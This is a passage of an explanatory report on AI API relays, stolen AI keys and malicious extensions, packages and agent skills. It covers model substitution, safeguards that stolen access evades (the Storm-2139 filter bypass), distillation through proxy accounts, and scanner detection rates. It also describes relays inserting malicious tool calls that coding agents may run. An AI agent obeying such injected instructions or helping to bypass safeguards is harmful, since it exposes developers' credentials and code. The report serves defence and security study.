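Even some of those six are doubtful. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, another small model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A model that small is very unlikely to score so high, which suggests that the test misidentified the substitute or that the services used different models at different times.

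The largest drop in quality was in a model that passed the identity test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly when accessed through Google and about 37% through each of the three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services limited the model's reasoning to save money. All three services appeared to be running the right model, although Qian cites this result as evidence of model swapping.

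In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss, then asked each question five times. The answers differed suspiciously from the official ones at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and at two of the other ten. At the worst relay, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 got 41% right, compared with 100% through Anthropic.

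The gap between cheap and expensive relays could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy in their smaller sample. All 20 relays had English-language sites and took cards or PayPal, so the sample leaves out much of the Chinese market.

When Wu, Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine suspicious relays still looked suspicious, as did two others, so a customer can't rely on a single check for long. The test can't identify the model behind an answer, because extra instructions added by the relay could also lower the score. It can also miss substitution. In simulations where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers, the test detected the change only 4% of the time.

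Some relays also reported far more tokens than the customer had sent. For one question that OpenAI counted as 36 tokens, three relays reported about 4,400. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens on identical requests, and account records confirmed that at least one charged for them. The relays may have added hidden instructions or changed the count. All three counts of about 4,400 included exactly 4,224 tokens marked as cached, meaning stored from an earlier request, so those three relays may share a supplier or software.

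### What a relay can read and change

A relay has to decrypt each request to forward it, so its operator can read everything that passes through. For a coding agent, this includes source code, the contents of files and any keys the agent comes across. According to Qian, several Chinese developers say that cheap access is only a way to attract customers and that the profit comes from selling the logs. Nobody has verified that operators do this systematically. Datasets of Claude's answers do circulate online with no clear origin, but they could have come from elsewhere. Buyers would have trouble finding out who held their data, because 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified belonged to individuals who didn't disclose their identities. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time the study appeared.

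An operator can also change a model's answer before it reaches the user. This is most dangerous with agents, because a relay could insert an instruction to run a command and the agent might carry it out with the developer's permissions. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers, a similar type of service, in which 9 inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused credentials that passed through them.

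Wu, Zhao and colleagues found no inserted malicious content in 3,332 answers from the relays they tested. The two results are compatible, because if about 2% of relays tamper with answers, a random sample of 20 would include no tampering relays about two times out of three. The requests were also short and carried no real credentials, so a relay that tampers only when there is something worth stealing would have behaved normally.

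In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls that the request had explicitly forbidden, although 24 came from a single relay and the tool was a dummy. Wu, Zhao and colleagues advise developers to have their own software reject forbidden calls, since a relay may not pass the restriction on.

Unit 42 warns that relay operators may search customers' sessions for sensitive data. If a developer's agent opens a configuration file while connected to a relay, the keys in that file could go to someone who already has a way to sell them.

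## Which provider safeguards stolen access gets around

A stolen key hides who is making a request, but it doesn't make an AI model more willing to help with something dangerous. Some provider safeguards, the measures an AI company uses against misuse, depend only on the content of a request, so they still apply to a thief. Others depend on the company knowing its customer, and when a key is stolen, the company applies those to the key's owner instead.

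### What each layer covers

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Effect of a stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| The model's refusals | The request | None |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | The request, the answer and the customer's settings | Little, unless the provider allows that customer looser filters |
| Limits in the customer's own product | Requests passing through that product | The thief skips them |
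| Account monitoring | Patterns in one customer's use | The thief's requests go on the victim's record |
| Identity checks | Whoever opened the account | The thief benefits from checks the victim passed |
| Regional limits | Where the customer is | The thief can pass for a customer in a permitted country |
| Vetted access | The provider's approval of one organization | The thief may get the restricted model too |
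| Bans | The account | The victim loses service, and the thief moves to another key |

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Azure, and has sued a group that got around its safeguards. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes those safeguards in detail as of February 2025. Some were in the model itself. OpenAI had removed the most explicit images from the training data for its image generator, DALL·E, and had taken steps to stop it from producing realistic faces of real people.

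Microsoft added classifiers, smaller models that checked prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm and rated the severity of each on four levels. These ran by default for every customer, so they also checked a thief's requests. Customers could adjust the filters, but only those Microsoft had approved could control them fully. Presumably a thief with an approved customer's key would get that customer's looser settings.

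Microsoft also required customers to build protections into their own products, such as human oversight, limits on inputs and outputs, and checks for fraudulent users. A thief with the key can send requests straight to the model, bypassing the product. The key behind a bank's mortgage chatbot, for example, could give a thief a general-purpose model without the bank's instructions to stick to mortgages.

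The remaining safeguards depend on the account. Azure customers had to give their name, location and contact details, and Microsoft offered OpenAI's models only to those who met its eligibility criteria. To detect abuse, it stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days, used software to look for repeated harmful requests, and had employees review what the software flagged. If they confirmed abuse, Microsoft emailed the customer, who usually had a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse could lead to suspension.

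Approved customers could also turn off this monitoring, for instance because they handled confidential data. Microsoft then stored none of their prompts, which would make misuse of a stolen key harder to notice and investigate.

### Vetted access

Companies offer some models only to approved organizations because those models could do more damage if misused. In April 2026 a group of outsiders gained access to one of these, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, without using a stolen API key. According to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location with the help of information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

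The Next Web reports that the group met in a private channel devoted to unreleased AI models, and that it gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof of its access. The group had used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

The case is still relevant to stolen credentials, because approving an organization in practice means trusting every login there, including those of its contractors. An attacker who stole one of those logins with an infostealer might be able to do what the group did with an insider's help. How much the attacker could do would depend on whether the restricted model required anything besides a valid login.

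### Storm-2139

The best-documented case of people using stolen AI access to make harmful content led to Microsoft's lawsuit. In July 2024, the company's AI incident team found that someone was using a customer's stolen key to create sexualized images of celebrities. The team revoked the key but soon saw more stolen keys on an anonymous message board, Microsoft said in May 2025. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139.

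Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users. The network ran a relay with a simple interface for making images, so customers didn't have to write code. It also got past Microsoft's content filters, and its customers made thousands of harmful images, many of them sexually explicit, misogynistic, violent or hateful.

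Microsoft's posts describe credentials that customers had left publicly exposed. In court, it alleged systematic theft from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but said it didn't know exactly how the group got the keys. It also found that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in stolen data. Leaked keys may have been enough to start the service, and the group may have added other sources later.

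In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation. When the court unsealed the case in January, Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft had revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. The seizure led some members to email Microsoft's lawyers and blame the others. One anonymous email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, a figure that Microsoft has not confirmed.

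The following month Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the identities of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases, and said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement there and abroad.

The February filing lists seven users of the service, four of whom had made abusive images of celebrities. The other three had used the stolen access but did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft's May 2025 article says ten people used the tools to make prohibited images, but the filing is the more careful source. Seven people are too few to estimate what most customers did, but even a service built to get around safeguards seems to have attracted people who just wanted free or cheap images.

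Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases, includes the seizure but no judgment or conviction in this case. It lists prison sentences in Egypt and arrests in Nigeria for two other groups, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned a similar result here. The claims against the defendants therefore remain allegations, although Microsoft's account of the stolen keys and the images is based on its own records.

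### Copying a model's abilities through proxies

Refusals and filters do little to stop someone from collecting very large numbers of ordinary answers to train a weaker model, a practice called distillation. Companies legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing ones. A single request for help with data analysis looks harmless and is suspicious only when thousands of similar requests arrive from accounts that act together, so detecting distillation depends on account monitoring.

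Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision |
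| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive ones |

That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could easily reach. Anthropic connected the accounts through shared payment methods, synchronized timing and technical data about the requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still copying. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

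The companies got around Anthropic's regional limits by using relays. One of these, the network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on the sign-up routes that fraudsters used most (education, security research and start-ups). It also now shares technical signs of these campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

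These were fraudulent accounts, not stolen keys. Whoever opened them lied to pass the identity checks, and banning one harms no innocent customer. A stolen key gives access to a real customer's account, which may go back years. That history could make the misuse look less suspicious at first, although a sudden change in a steady customer's habits may also be easier to spot than odd behaviour in a new account. A relay can use both sources, so a company that buys access from a relay may not know which it is getting.

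In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic accused, and covers copying from GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The advisory's summary lists five routes: the AI companies' own APIs, cloud providers, services that combine many models, transfer stations, and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers. It does not list stolen keys. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, comparing how much customers use with what they pay, and sharing information between companies. They also suggest subtly changing the answers sent to suspected copiers so that the answers are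 less useful for training.

### How much copying explains Chinese progress

The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim, that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. An unnamed US official told them that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

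The public figures can't settle this because they count requests, and how much those requests matter depends on the quality of the answers and the stage of training at which a company uses them. A direct test would compare a model trained on the copied answers with the same model trained without them. Only the Chinese companies could run this test on their own models.

DeepSeek is the hardest case to judge. It accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted, though it may have taken more from other American companies. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the advisory's list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, long after R1 and the original V3 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3, but the mismatch is still a reason to be cautious about the advisory's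 details.

The accusers also have interests at stake. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports US limits on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that distillation strengthens the case for those limits, since copying at scale also takes advanced chips. But Reuters suggests that distillation could weaken the limits by letting Chinese developers build on American models' abilities. Both could be right if companies that copy need fewer chips but still need some.

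MiniMax probably gained a lot in coding and tool use, because it took the most and quickly redirected its traffic when a better model appeared. The broader claim that copying is the core of Chinese AI development goes further than the published evidence.

Better enforcement might not change much either. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made accusations similar to Anthropic's and that the White House had taken up the issue by April. Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plan would frighten China's AI companies.

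### What it costs the victim

When a thief uses a stolen key to make prohibited content, the provider's records show the victim's account making it. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft had to investigate to find out that the customers' keys had been stolen. A company that gets an abuse warning about requests it never made should suspect theft, and the warning may be the first sign. Comet, too, learned of the theft from Opik through an AI provider.

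The contract may not help the victim much. Microsoft's customer agreement makes customers responsible when their "end users" break the rules. It is debatable whether a thief counts as an end user, and a victim would not want to argue the point while its service was suspended. In its posts about Storm-2139, Microsoft mentions helping affected customers improve their security and does not report suspending any of them. That is encouraging, but Microsoft already knew the keys were stolen and had a public case to make. A small customer whose key turns up in a relay may have to convince a support team that it didn't send the requests.

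Even when the provider believes the victim, it will want to cancel the stolen key, and every product that uses the key will then stop working until the owner replaces it. If someone used the stolen key for distillation and the provider followed the agencies' advice to change answers for suspected copiers, the victim might also get worse answers without being told why.

How much data a thief can see depends on the credential. On Azure, API keys gave access to the functions that handle content, which the complaint says included file uploads and custom training, so a stolen key might expose documents that a company had uploaded. Microsoft kept prompts for abuse monitoring in a separate store for its reviewers, and nothing in the complaint suggests that a customer's key opened it. A session token for a chat service exposes more, since it usually gives access to the victim's past conversations.

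### How much harm has followed

The public record gives only limited support for the claim, sometimes made, that stealing AI access gets around AI safety measures altogether. In most of the cases covered so far, the documented harm was a large bill, copied data or a banned account. Storm-2139 involved thousands of abusive images of real people, but the group needed a separate way past the filters, which would probably have worked from a paid account too, at least until Microsoft closed it. The stolen keys made the images free to produce, hid the users' identities, and meant a ban would fall on somebody else.

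The number of documented cases probably understates the misuse. If the owner of a key never notices the theft, the provider may mistake the thief for an ordinary customer breaking the rules. Relays mix many people's requests, which makes it hard to trace a harmful one to a person, and companies choose which incidents to publish. It isn't clear how much misuse goes undocumented. Many buyers of relay access want cheap help with code. Someone planning harm can often open a fraudulent account or run an open-weight model on their own computer instead, so stolen keys may add fairly little to what that person could already do.

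That reasoning is weakest for vetted access, because the restricted model may have no equally capable substitute and the provider may have relaxed its refusals for approved users. A stolen login would give a thief abilities that the provider had withheld from the public. The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview came close to this situation, and their lack of interest in attacking anyone seems to have kept it from becoming a serious incident.

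## Store review, takedown and release delays

An AI company can respond to a stolen key only after somebody uses it. The stores that distribute extensions, packages and skills can act earlier, because most of the attacks described so far passed through one of them. A store can check what a publisher uploads, remove it later, and sometimes disable installed copies.

### Stores that check before listing

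JetBrains runs automatic checks on each uploaded plugin, and its staff then review every new plugin and update and test its interface. Its approval guidelines for publishers promise a manual, one-by-one review (JetBrains, 2023). The 15 plugins that stole AI keys still passed. A reviewer who tried one would have seen a working assistant that asked for a key and then used it, so only the code or the network traffic would have revealed the theft.

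Google reviews new extensions and updates before they appear in the Chrome Web Store. If the owners of the ad blockers that copied people's chats added the copying code in an update, that update passed review too.

Microsoft relies more on scanning. Its Visual Studio Marketplace scans each incoming extension for malware, scans it again shortly after publication and periodically rescans the whole store, according to The Hacker News (2026). Repeat scans can catch malware that antivirus companies had not yet learned to recognize when it was published. If Microsoft confirms that an extension is malicious, it adds the extension to a block list, and Visual Studio Code uninstalls it from users' computers.

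Open VSX, the public store where Cursor gets its extensions, used to investigate extensions mainly after somebody reported them. The Eclipse Foundation runs the store, and its *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* explains why that stopped being enough as the number of uploads grew. The foundation designed new checks for imitated names, accidentally published secrets and known malicious patterns. Suspicious uploads go into quarantine until someone reviews them. The foundation planned to run the checks in February 2026 without blocking anything, to reduce false alarms, and to start enforcing them in March.

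Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that helped pay for the work and has an interest in its success, says Open VSX can now revoke a suspicious publisher's access tokens immediately. It also says the store now catches malicious uploads before distribution, but doesn't say how many it has blocked.

In May 2025 the security company Koi reported a flaw in the Open VSX store's own system for automatically publishing some extensions. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory*, the foundation had fully fixed the flaw by 24 June and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, but deactivated 81 extensions as a precaution.

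Even perfect checks at Open VSX would not have stopped the altered Claude Code extension, which the attacker put straight into Cursor's cache.

### Recommended extensions that did not exist

In January 2026 Koi reported a different weakness in editors that use Open VSX. Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Trae are modified versions of Visual Studio Code, and they had inherited its list of recommended extensions. The editor suggests these extensions when, for example, the user opens a certain type of file. Microsoft wrote the list for its own marketplace, and some of the extensions on it did not exist on Open VSX.

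Nobody had claimed the publisher names of those missing extensions. An attacker could have registered one and uploaded malware, which the editors would have recommended to their users. Koi registered the names first and uploaded harmless placeholders. More than 500 developers installed one named after a PostgreSQL database tool, although it did nothing.

Cursor and Google changed their editors, and the Eclipse Foundation tightened its controls on Open VSX. A check for similar names might not have caught this problem, because the genuine extensions were in Microsoft's store and Open VSX had nothing to compare the names with.

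### Registries that publish first

npm and PyPI put a new package version online as soon as its publisher uploads it, with no human review. They depend on scanning and on reports from security companies to find malware afterwards. PyPI can quarantine a project, which stops new installations while its administrators investigate, as it did with LiteLLM.

PyPI's administrators reported that in 2025 they dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. That is quick for a small team, but it doesn't include the time before someone reports the malware. The fake packages gptplus and claudeai-eng were on PyPI for about a year before Kaspersky reported them.

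After the first Shai-Hulud attack, in September 2025, GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages from npm, which it owns, and blocked uploads that showed signs of the same malware. But removing a package from a registry may not remove every copy. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of PyPI in which malicious packages remained available after their discovery from mirrors, which are copies of the registry that other people run.

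### Skill stores

ClawHub, OpenClaw's store, now scans skills before listing them. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, describe the process as of 31 May 2026. VirusTotal checked each skill's files for known malware, a pattern search looked for risky code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assessed the instructions and the access they required. A language model then weighed the results and labelled the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Of 67,453 skills, it labelled 206 malicious (0.3%) and 25,504 suspicious (38%).

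Warnings are hard to act on when they cover more than a third of a store's products, and Koc and colleagues mention studies in which engineers routinely ignored or suppressed such alerts. ClawHub has since refined its labels. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* separates how much power a skill has from how worried the user should be, and the public summary leaves out findings that the scanners are unsure of. A skill that needs a password to publish articles may therefore be rated medium risk without being considered suspicious. The audit mainly checks whether the access a skill requests fits its stated purpose.

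According to ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety*, staff can also act after publication by hiding a listing, banning an account or revoking its tokens, and publishers can appeal. When OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal, it warned users that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe.

Publishers do not log in to Vercel's skills.sh store, according to *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). The store lists a skill once somebody installs it with its command-line tool, unless that user has turned off usage reporting. It shows the results of outside scanners but downloads the files directly from GitHub, so a skill can change after a scan. The malicious Paperclip skills exploited this arrangement.

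Holzbauer and colleagues also found 121 skills on skills.sh and another store, SkillsDirectory, that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories. An attacker could have registered the old owners' account names and replaced the skills. Half of the affected skills had 25 downloads or fewer, though one had 2,032. The researchers reserved the names and advised the stores to host their own copies of skills, as ClawHub does. Hosting copies would also let a store scan exactly the files that users receive.

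### How long malicious releases stay available

| Case | Time available | Possible exposure |
|---|---|---|
| gptplus and claudeai-eng on PyPI | About a year | Roughly 1,700 downloads each |
| Key-stealing JetBrains plugins | Up to seven and a half months | 69,990 downloads, possibly inflated |
| Malicious Paperclip skills | About three weeks after the change | Over 1.7 million displayed installs, some from before the change |
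| Altered Claude Code extension in Cursor | About 11 hours | At most 5,000 users |
| Altered LiteLLM on PyPI | About 40 minutes | About 88,000 downloads in a typical 40 minutes |
| Malicious Nx Console extension | Minutes | Users whose editors updated during that time |

The fakes lasted longest and the altered versions of popular tools disappeared soonest, but popular tools reach people much faster. At its usual rate, LiteLLM would get about 11,000 downloads in five minutes, though not all of them would be of the altered version.

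Many of these installations happen automatically, and malware can copy the keys on a machine within seconds of running. If a developer's editor installs the update within two minutes of its release, a takedown at ten minutes may come too late to protect those keys.

JetBrains and Microsoft can remotely disable or uninstall a malicious extension, but npm and PyPI can't do the same for packages already on people's computers. Removing the malicious software remotely does not revoke any keys it has already stolen.

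### How well scanners find malicious skills

Several research groups tested skill scanners in 2026. Each used a set of known malicious skills and a set of harmless ones, and counted how many of each the scanner flagged. These are some of the results:

| Test by | Malicious and harmless skills | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 3,944 and 4,000 | Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
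| | | Tencent's A.I.G | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| | | VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Ou and colleagues | 157 and 299 | Tencent's A.I.G | 87.3% | 16.7% |
| | | SkillLite | 73.7% | 4.8% |
| | | SkillWard | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 80 and 60 | Cisco, default settings | 91% | 55% |
| Wang and colleagues | 839 and 545 | Classifier based on word patterns | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| | | Cisco, without a language model | 2.5% | 1.1% |

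No scanner in the table combines a high catch rate with few false alarms. Guo and colleagues explain that this is difficult because harmless skills also install helper programs, run commands and ask for login tokens. Such a step is often malicious because the skill's advertised task doesn't require it. Scanners that use a language model can check whether the task requires a step, but they often get it wrong. Scanners that look for known malware rarely flag a harmless skill, but they miss attacks written as ordinary instructions.

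Detection rates also depend heavily on which skills are tested. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the full set, most of which the researchers had generated, but 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills they had found in real use. Most of those 703 delivered recognizable malware. VirusTotal caught 9% of the 33 that mainly stole credentials, while three scanners that use language models caught between 61% and 82%. A store that relied on antivirus results would therefore catch most skills that use the most common attack but miss most of those that steal keys directly.

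Cisco's scanner performed very differently depending on its settings and the test material. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), it caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues ran it with stricter settings, and it caught almost nothing. They gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction file, which left out any harmful code in separate scripts, so their figures understate how well the scanners can do with a whole skill.

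Wang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on skills from several collections. The best one flagged about 9% of harmless skills in a random sample from the same collections, but 62.4% in collections it had not seen in training. It had apparently learned features specific to the training collections and flagged skills that lacked them. A store receives unfamiliar skills every day, so it should expect a false-positive rate closer to 62% than 9% from a classifier of this kind.

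SkillLite's 4.8% looks like the best compromise in the table, but Ou, Deng and colleagues (*SkillLite*, 2026) designed the scanner themselves. It uses a small model that a company can run on its own computers, so private code need not go to an outside AI service. It still missed about 41 of Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious skills.

Combining scanners helps less than one might expect. In the ClawHub data, only 468 skills drew warnings from all three scanners, and 82% of the flagged skills drew a warning from just one. Of the 206 skills labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. The language model that assigned the labels received the scanner results as input, so this gap partly reflects how much weight it gave each scanner. Guo and colleagues tried pairing package scanners with tools that detect prompt injection. Accepting an alarm from either tool produced a large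 number of false alarms, and requiring both to agree missed most attacks.

### What a flagged skill is worth

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms, because malicious skills are so rare. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If those were the only malicious ones, a scanner that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless skills (both assumed rates) would raise about 149 correct alarms and 982 false ones.

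- Malicious skills flagged: 0.95 × 157 ≈ 149
- Harmless skills flagged: 0.01 × 98,223 ≈ 982
- Share of alarms that are real: 149 ÷ (149 + 982) ≈ 13%

A reviewer would have to examine 1,131 flagged skills to find 149 malicious ones, and the scanner would miss eight more. Catching all 157 would raise the share of real alarms only to 14%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.15% would help far more, making half the alarms real. At the 1% rate, including the 80 or so attacks that Liu and colleagues may have missed would raise the share only to 19%.

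The assumed 1% false alarm rate is optimistic but achievable in some tests. *SkillGate* (2026) reports that its own scanner flagged 17 of 1,500 harmless skills (1.13%), while two existing tools flagged 17.4% and 50.4% of the same skills. At the rates Ou and colleagues measured for SkillLite, the store in this example would get about 116 real alarms and 4,700 false ones, so about 2% of alarms would be real. With Tencent's scanner, fewer than 1% would be real.

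Holzbauer and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real stores. ClawHub's own scanner flagged 42% of the skills it checked, while one scanner on skills.sh flagged 3.8%. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and only 33 by all five.

The researchers then had a model compare the skill with the GitHub project around it in 2,887 cases flagged by both Cisco's scanner and a language model. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is good evidence that most of the alarms were false, but not that all of them were. The model read only short extracts of each project, and a careful attacker could supply a convincing project. The Paperclip attacker copied the real project's code, which might well have passed this check. Two reviewers checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and found them all harmless, but a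 sample that small could easily include no malicious projects even if 10% of the flagged projects were malicious.

A store can reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. Etteib and colleagues set their detector so that it flagged no harmless skill during tuning. Their scan of three stores cost an estimated $34 and would have wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of the skills even if all the disputed cases were harmless. But in a laboratory test with the same setting, the detector caught just 11 of 21 malicious skills.

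Checking flagged skills therefore takes much more work than scanning for them. A store could automatically block skills when the evidence is strong, such as when a file matches known malware, and have people review the less certain cases. Blocking everything a sensitive scanner flags would remove thousands of useful skills, and publishers would soon demand that the store stop.

### Release delays

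Users can also protect themselves by waiting to install new versions. With a release delay of seven days, the installer chooses the newest version that is at least a week old. If somebody discovers and removes a malicious version during that week, the user never receives it. The package managers pnpm and Yarn, which install packages from npm, have a setting for this delay.

William Woodruff, a security engineer, examined ten well-known supply-chain attacks in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025). In eight of them, the malicious version was available for less than a week, so waiting seven days to install new versions would have protected users. A fourteen-day wait would have been enough for all but one, a backdoor in the compression software XZ Utils that went unnoticed for about five weeks. The sample includes only publicly known attacks, which probably makes detection look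 faster than it is.

A week's delay before installing new releases would have kept out the altered LiteLLM, and also the malicious Nx Console if the editor had applied the delay to extensions. It would have done much less against the fake JetBrains plugins and gptplus, which were available for months. A delay mainly protects people updating a popular tool they already use.

Waiting to install a new version works only if someone inspects it in the meantime. Security companies scan new packages without using them in real projects, and Socket typically caught the TrapDoor packages within minutes. Package users who wait are therefore mostly relying on professional scanners, rather than less cautious users, to find malware.

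Some malicious releases are still discovered only because someone installs them. An engineer at FutureSearch found the altered LiteLLM after a mistake in the malware crashed his computer. If he had waited a week before installing new releases, someone else would have had to find it. Plugins and skills probably get less outside scrutiny than packages, so a delay protects their users less. The malicious Paperclip skills would have outlasted a seven-day delay by about two weeks.

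A release delay also depends on a reliable release date. In the Trivy attack, the attackers moved existing version labels to malicious code, so a check on the label's age could have let the code through. The altered Claude Code extension may also have passed such a check, since the attacker replaced cached copies. Skills that an agent downloads directly from GitHub often have no numbered releases, so users would have to choose a past version of the files and stay on it.

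The main drawback of release delays is that they also hold back security fixes. Once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and anyone still waiting remains vulnerable. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, reduces this problem by exempting security updates from its waiting period. Security updates depend on a published advisory about a known flaw, so an attacker can't get past the delay by describing a malicious release as urgent. The exemption doesn't help if the developer publishes the advisory late or not at all.

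Nobody seems to have measured how many break-ins delays prevent compared with how many they allow. A delay of several days probably prevents more than it allows on developers' laptops and build servers, which hold many credentials and usually can't be reached from the public internet. A public web server is more exposed to newly disclosed flaws, so its owner has more reason to install security fixes immediately and delay only other updates.

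## Limiting, expiring and revoking keys

Once malware gets past a store's checks and a release delay, what a thief can do with a stolen key depends on the limits its owner or the AI company set beforehand. The potential financial loss is the easiest harm to quantify.

### What a stolen key costs per hour

The bill for a stolen key is roughly the thief's spending rate multiplied by the time until the key stops working. Sysdig's worst case from 2024 was $46,080 a day, or $32 a minute.

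| What ends the spending | Time the thief has | Bill at $32 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| The owner notices after ten hours | 10 hours | $19,200 |
| The key expires three hours after its owner created it | At most 3 hours | At most $5,760 |
| A monthly cap of $2,000 | About 63 minutes | $2,000 |
| A daily cap of $500 that takes effect ten minutes late | About 26 minutes | About $820 |
| A daily cap of $500 that takes effect at once | About 16 minutes | $500 |
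| The owner deletes the key, but it works for 23 more minutes | 23 minutes | $736 on top of the earlier bill |

Most thefts probably run up charges more slowly than Sysdig's worst case, but at least one reported case came close. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites a developer who reported on Reddit being charged $82,000 within 48 hours of losing a Gemini key, or about $1,700 an hour. Truffle Security sells software that finds leaked secrets.

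Daily and monthly caps suit different thefts. With a $2,000 monthly cap, a fast thief can spend the full amount in about an hour, but the loss then stops until the next month. A $500 daily cap reduces the first night's loss, but it resets each day, so a theft that nobody notices for a week could cost $3,500.

Anthropic's customers can also set rate limits for each model, which restrict how much a group of keys can use in a given time, according to Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console*. Halving the rate limit halves the most a thief can spend in an hour, but a limit set too low would slow the customer's own products at busy times.

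### Permissions and separate keys

Limiting a key to certain services protects everything else on the account. Truffle Security's *Google API keys weren't secrets but then Gemini changed the rules* explains how some Google keys without that limit became AI credentials. For years, Google told developers to put keys for services such as Maps directly into their websites' public code, where they mainly identified the project to bill. A new key was "Unrestricted" by default, so it worked with every service enabled in its project. If a colleague later enabled the Gemini API in that project, anyone who copied the old Maps key from the website could use Gemini, and possibly open files the company had uploaded there.

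Truffle Security found nearly 3,000 public keys that had gained access to Gemini in this way. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that the mobile security company Quokka scanned 250,000 phone apps and found Google keys in 39.5% of them, more than 35,000 distinct keys in total. That count covers Google keys of every kind, so it doesn't show how many could reach Gemini.

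Google has since announced that the Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026 and that it planned to reject all keys of the older "standard" type from September. According to Google, keys that developers create in Google AI Studio, its site for building with Gemini, are now tied to a service account, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person, and by default work only with the Gemini API. A Maps key on a public website should therefore no longer give access to Gemini by accident. A thief can still run up a Gemini bill with a stolen Gemini key.

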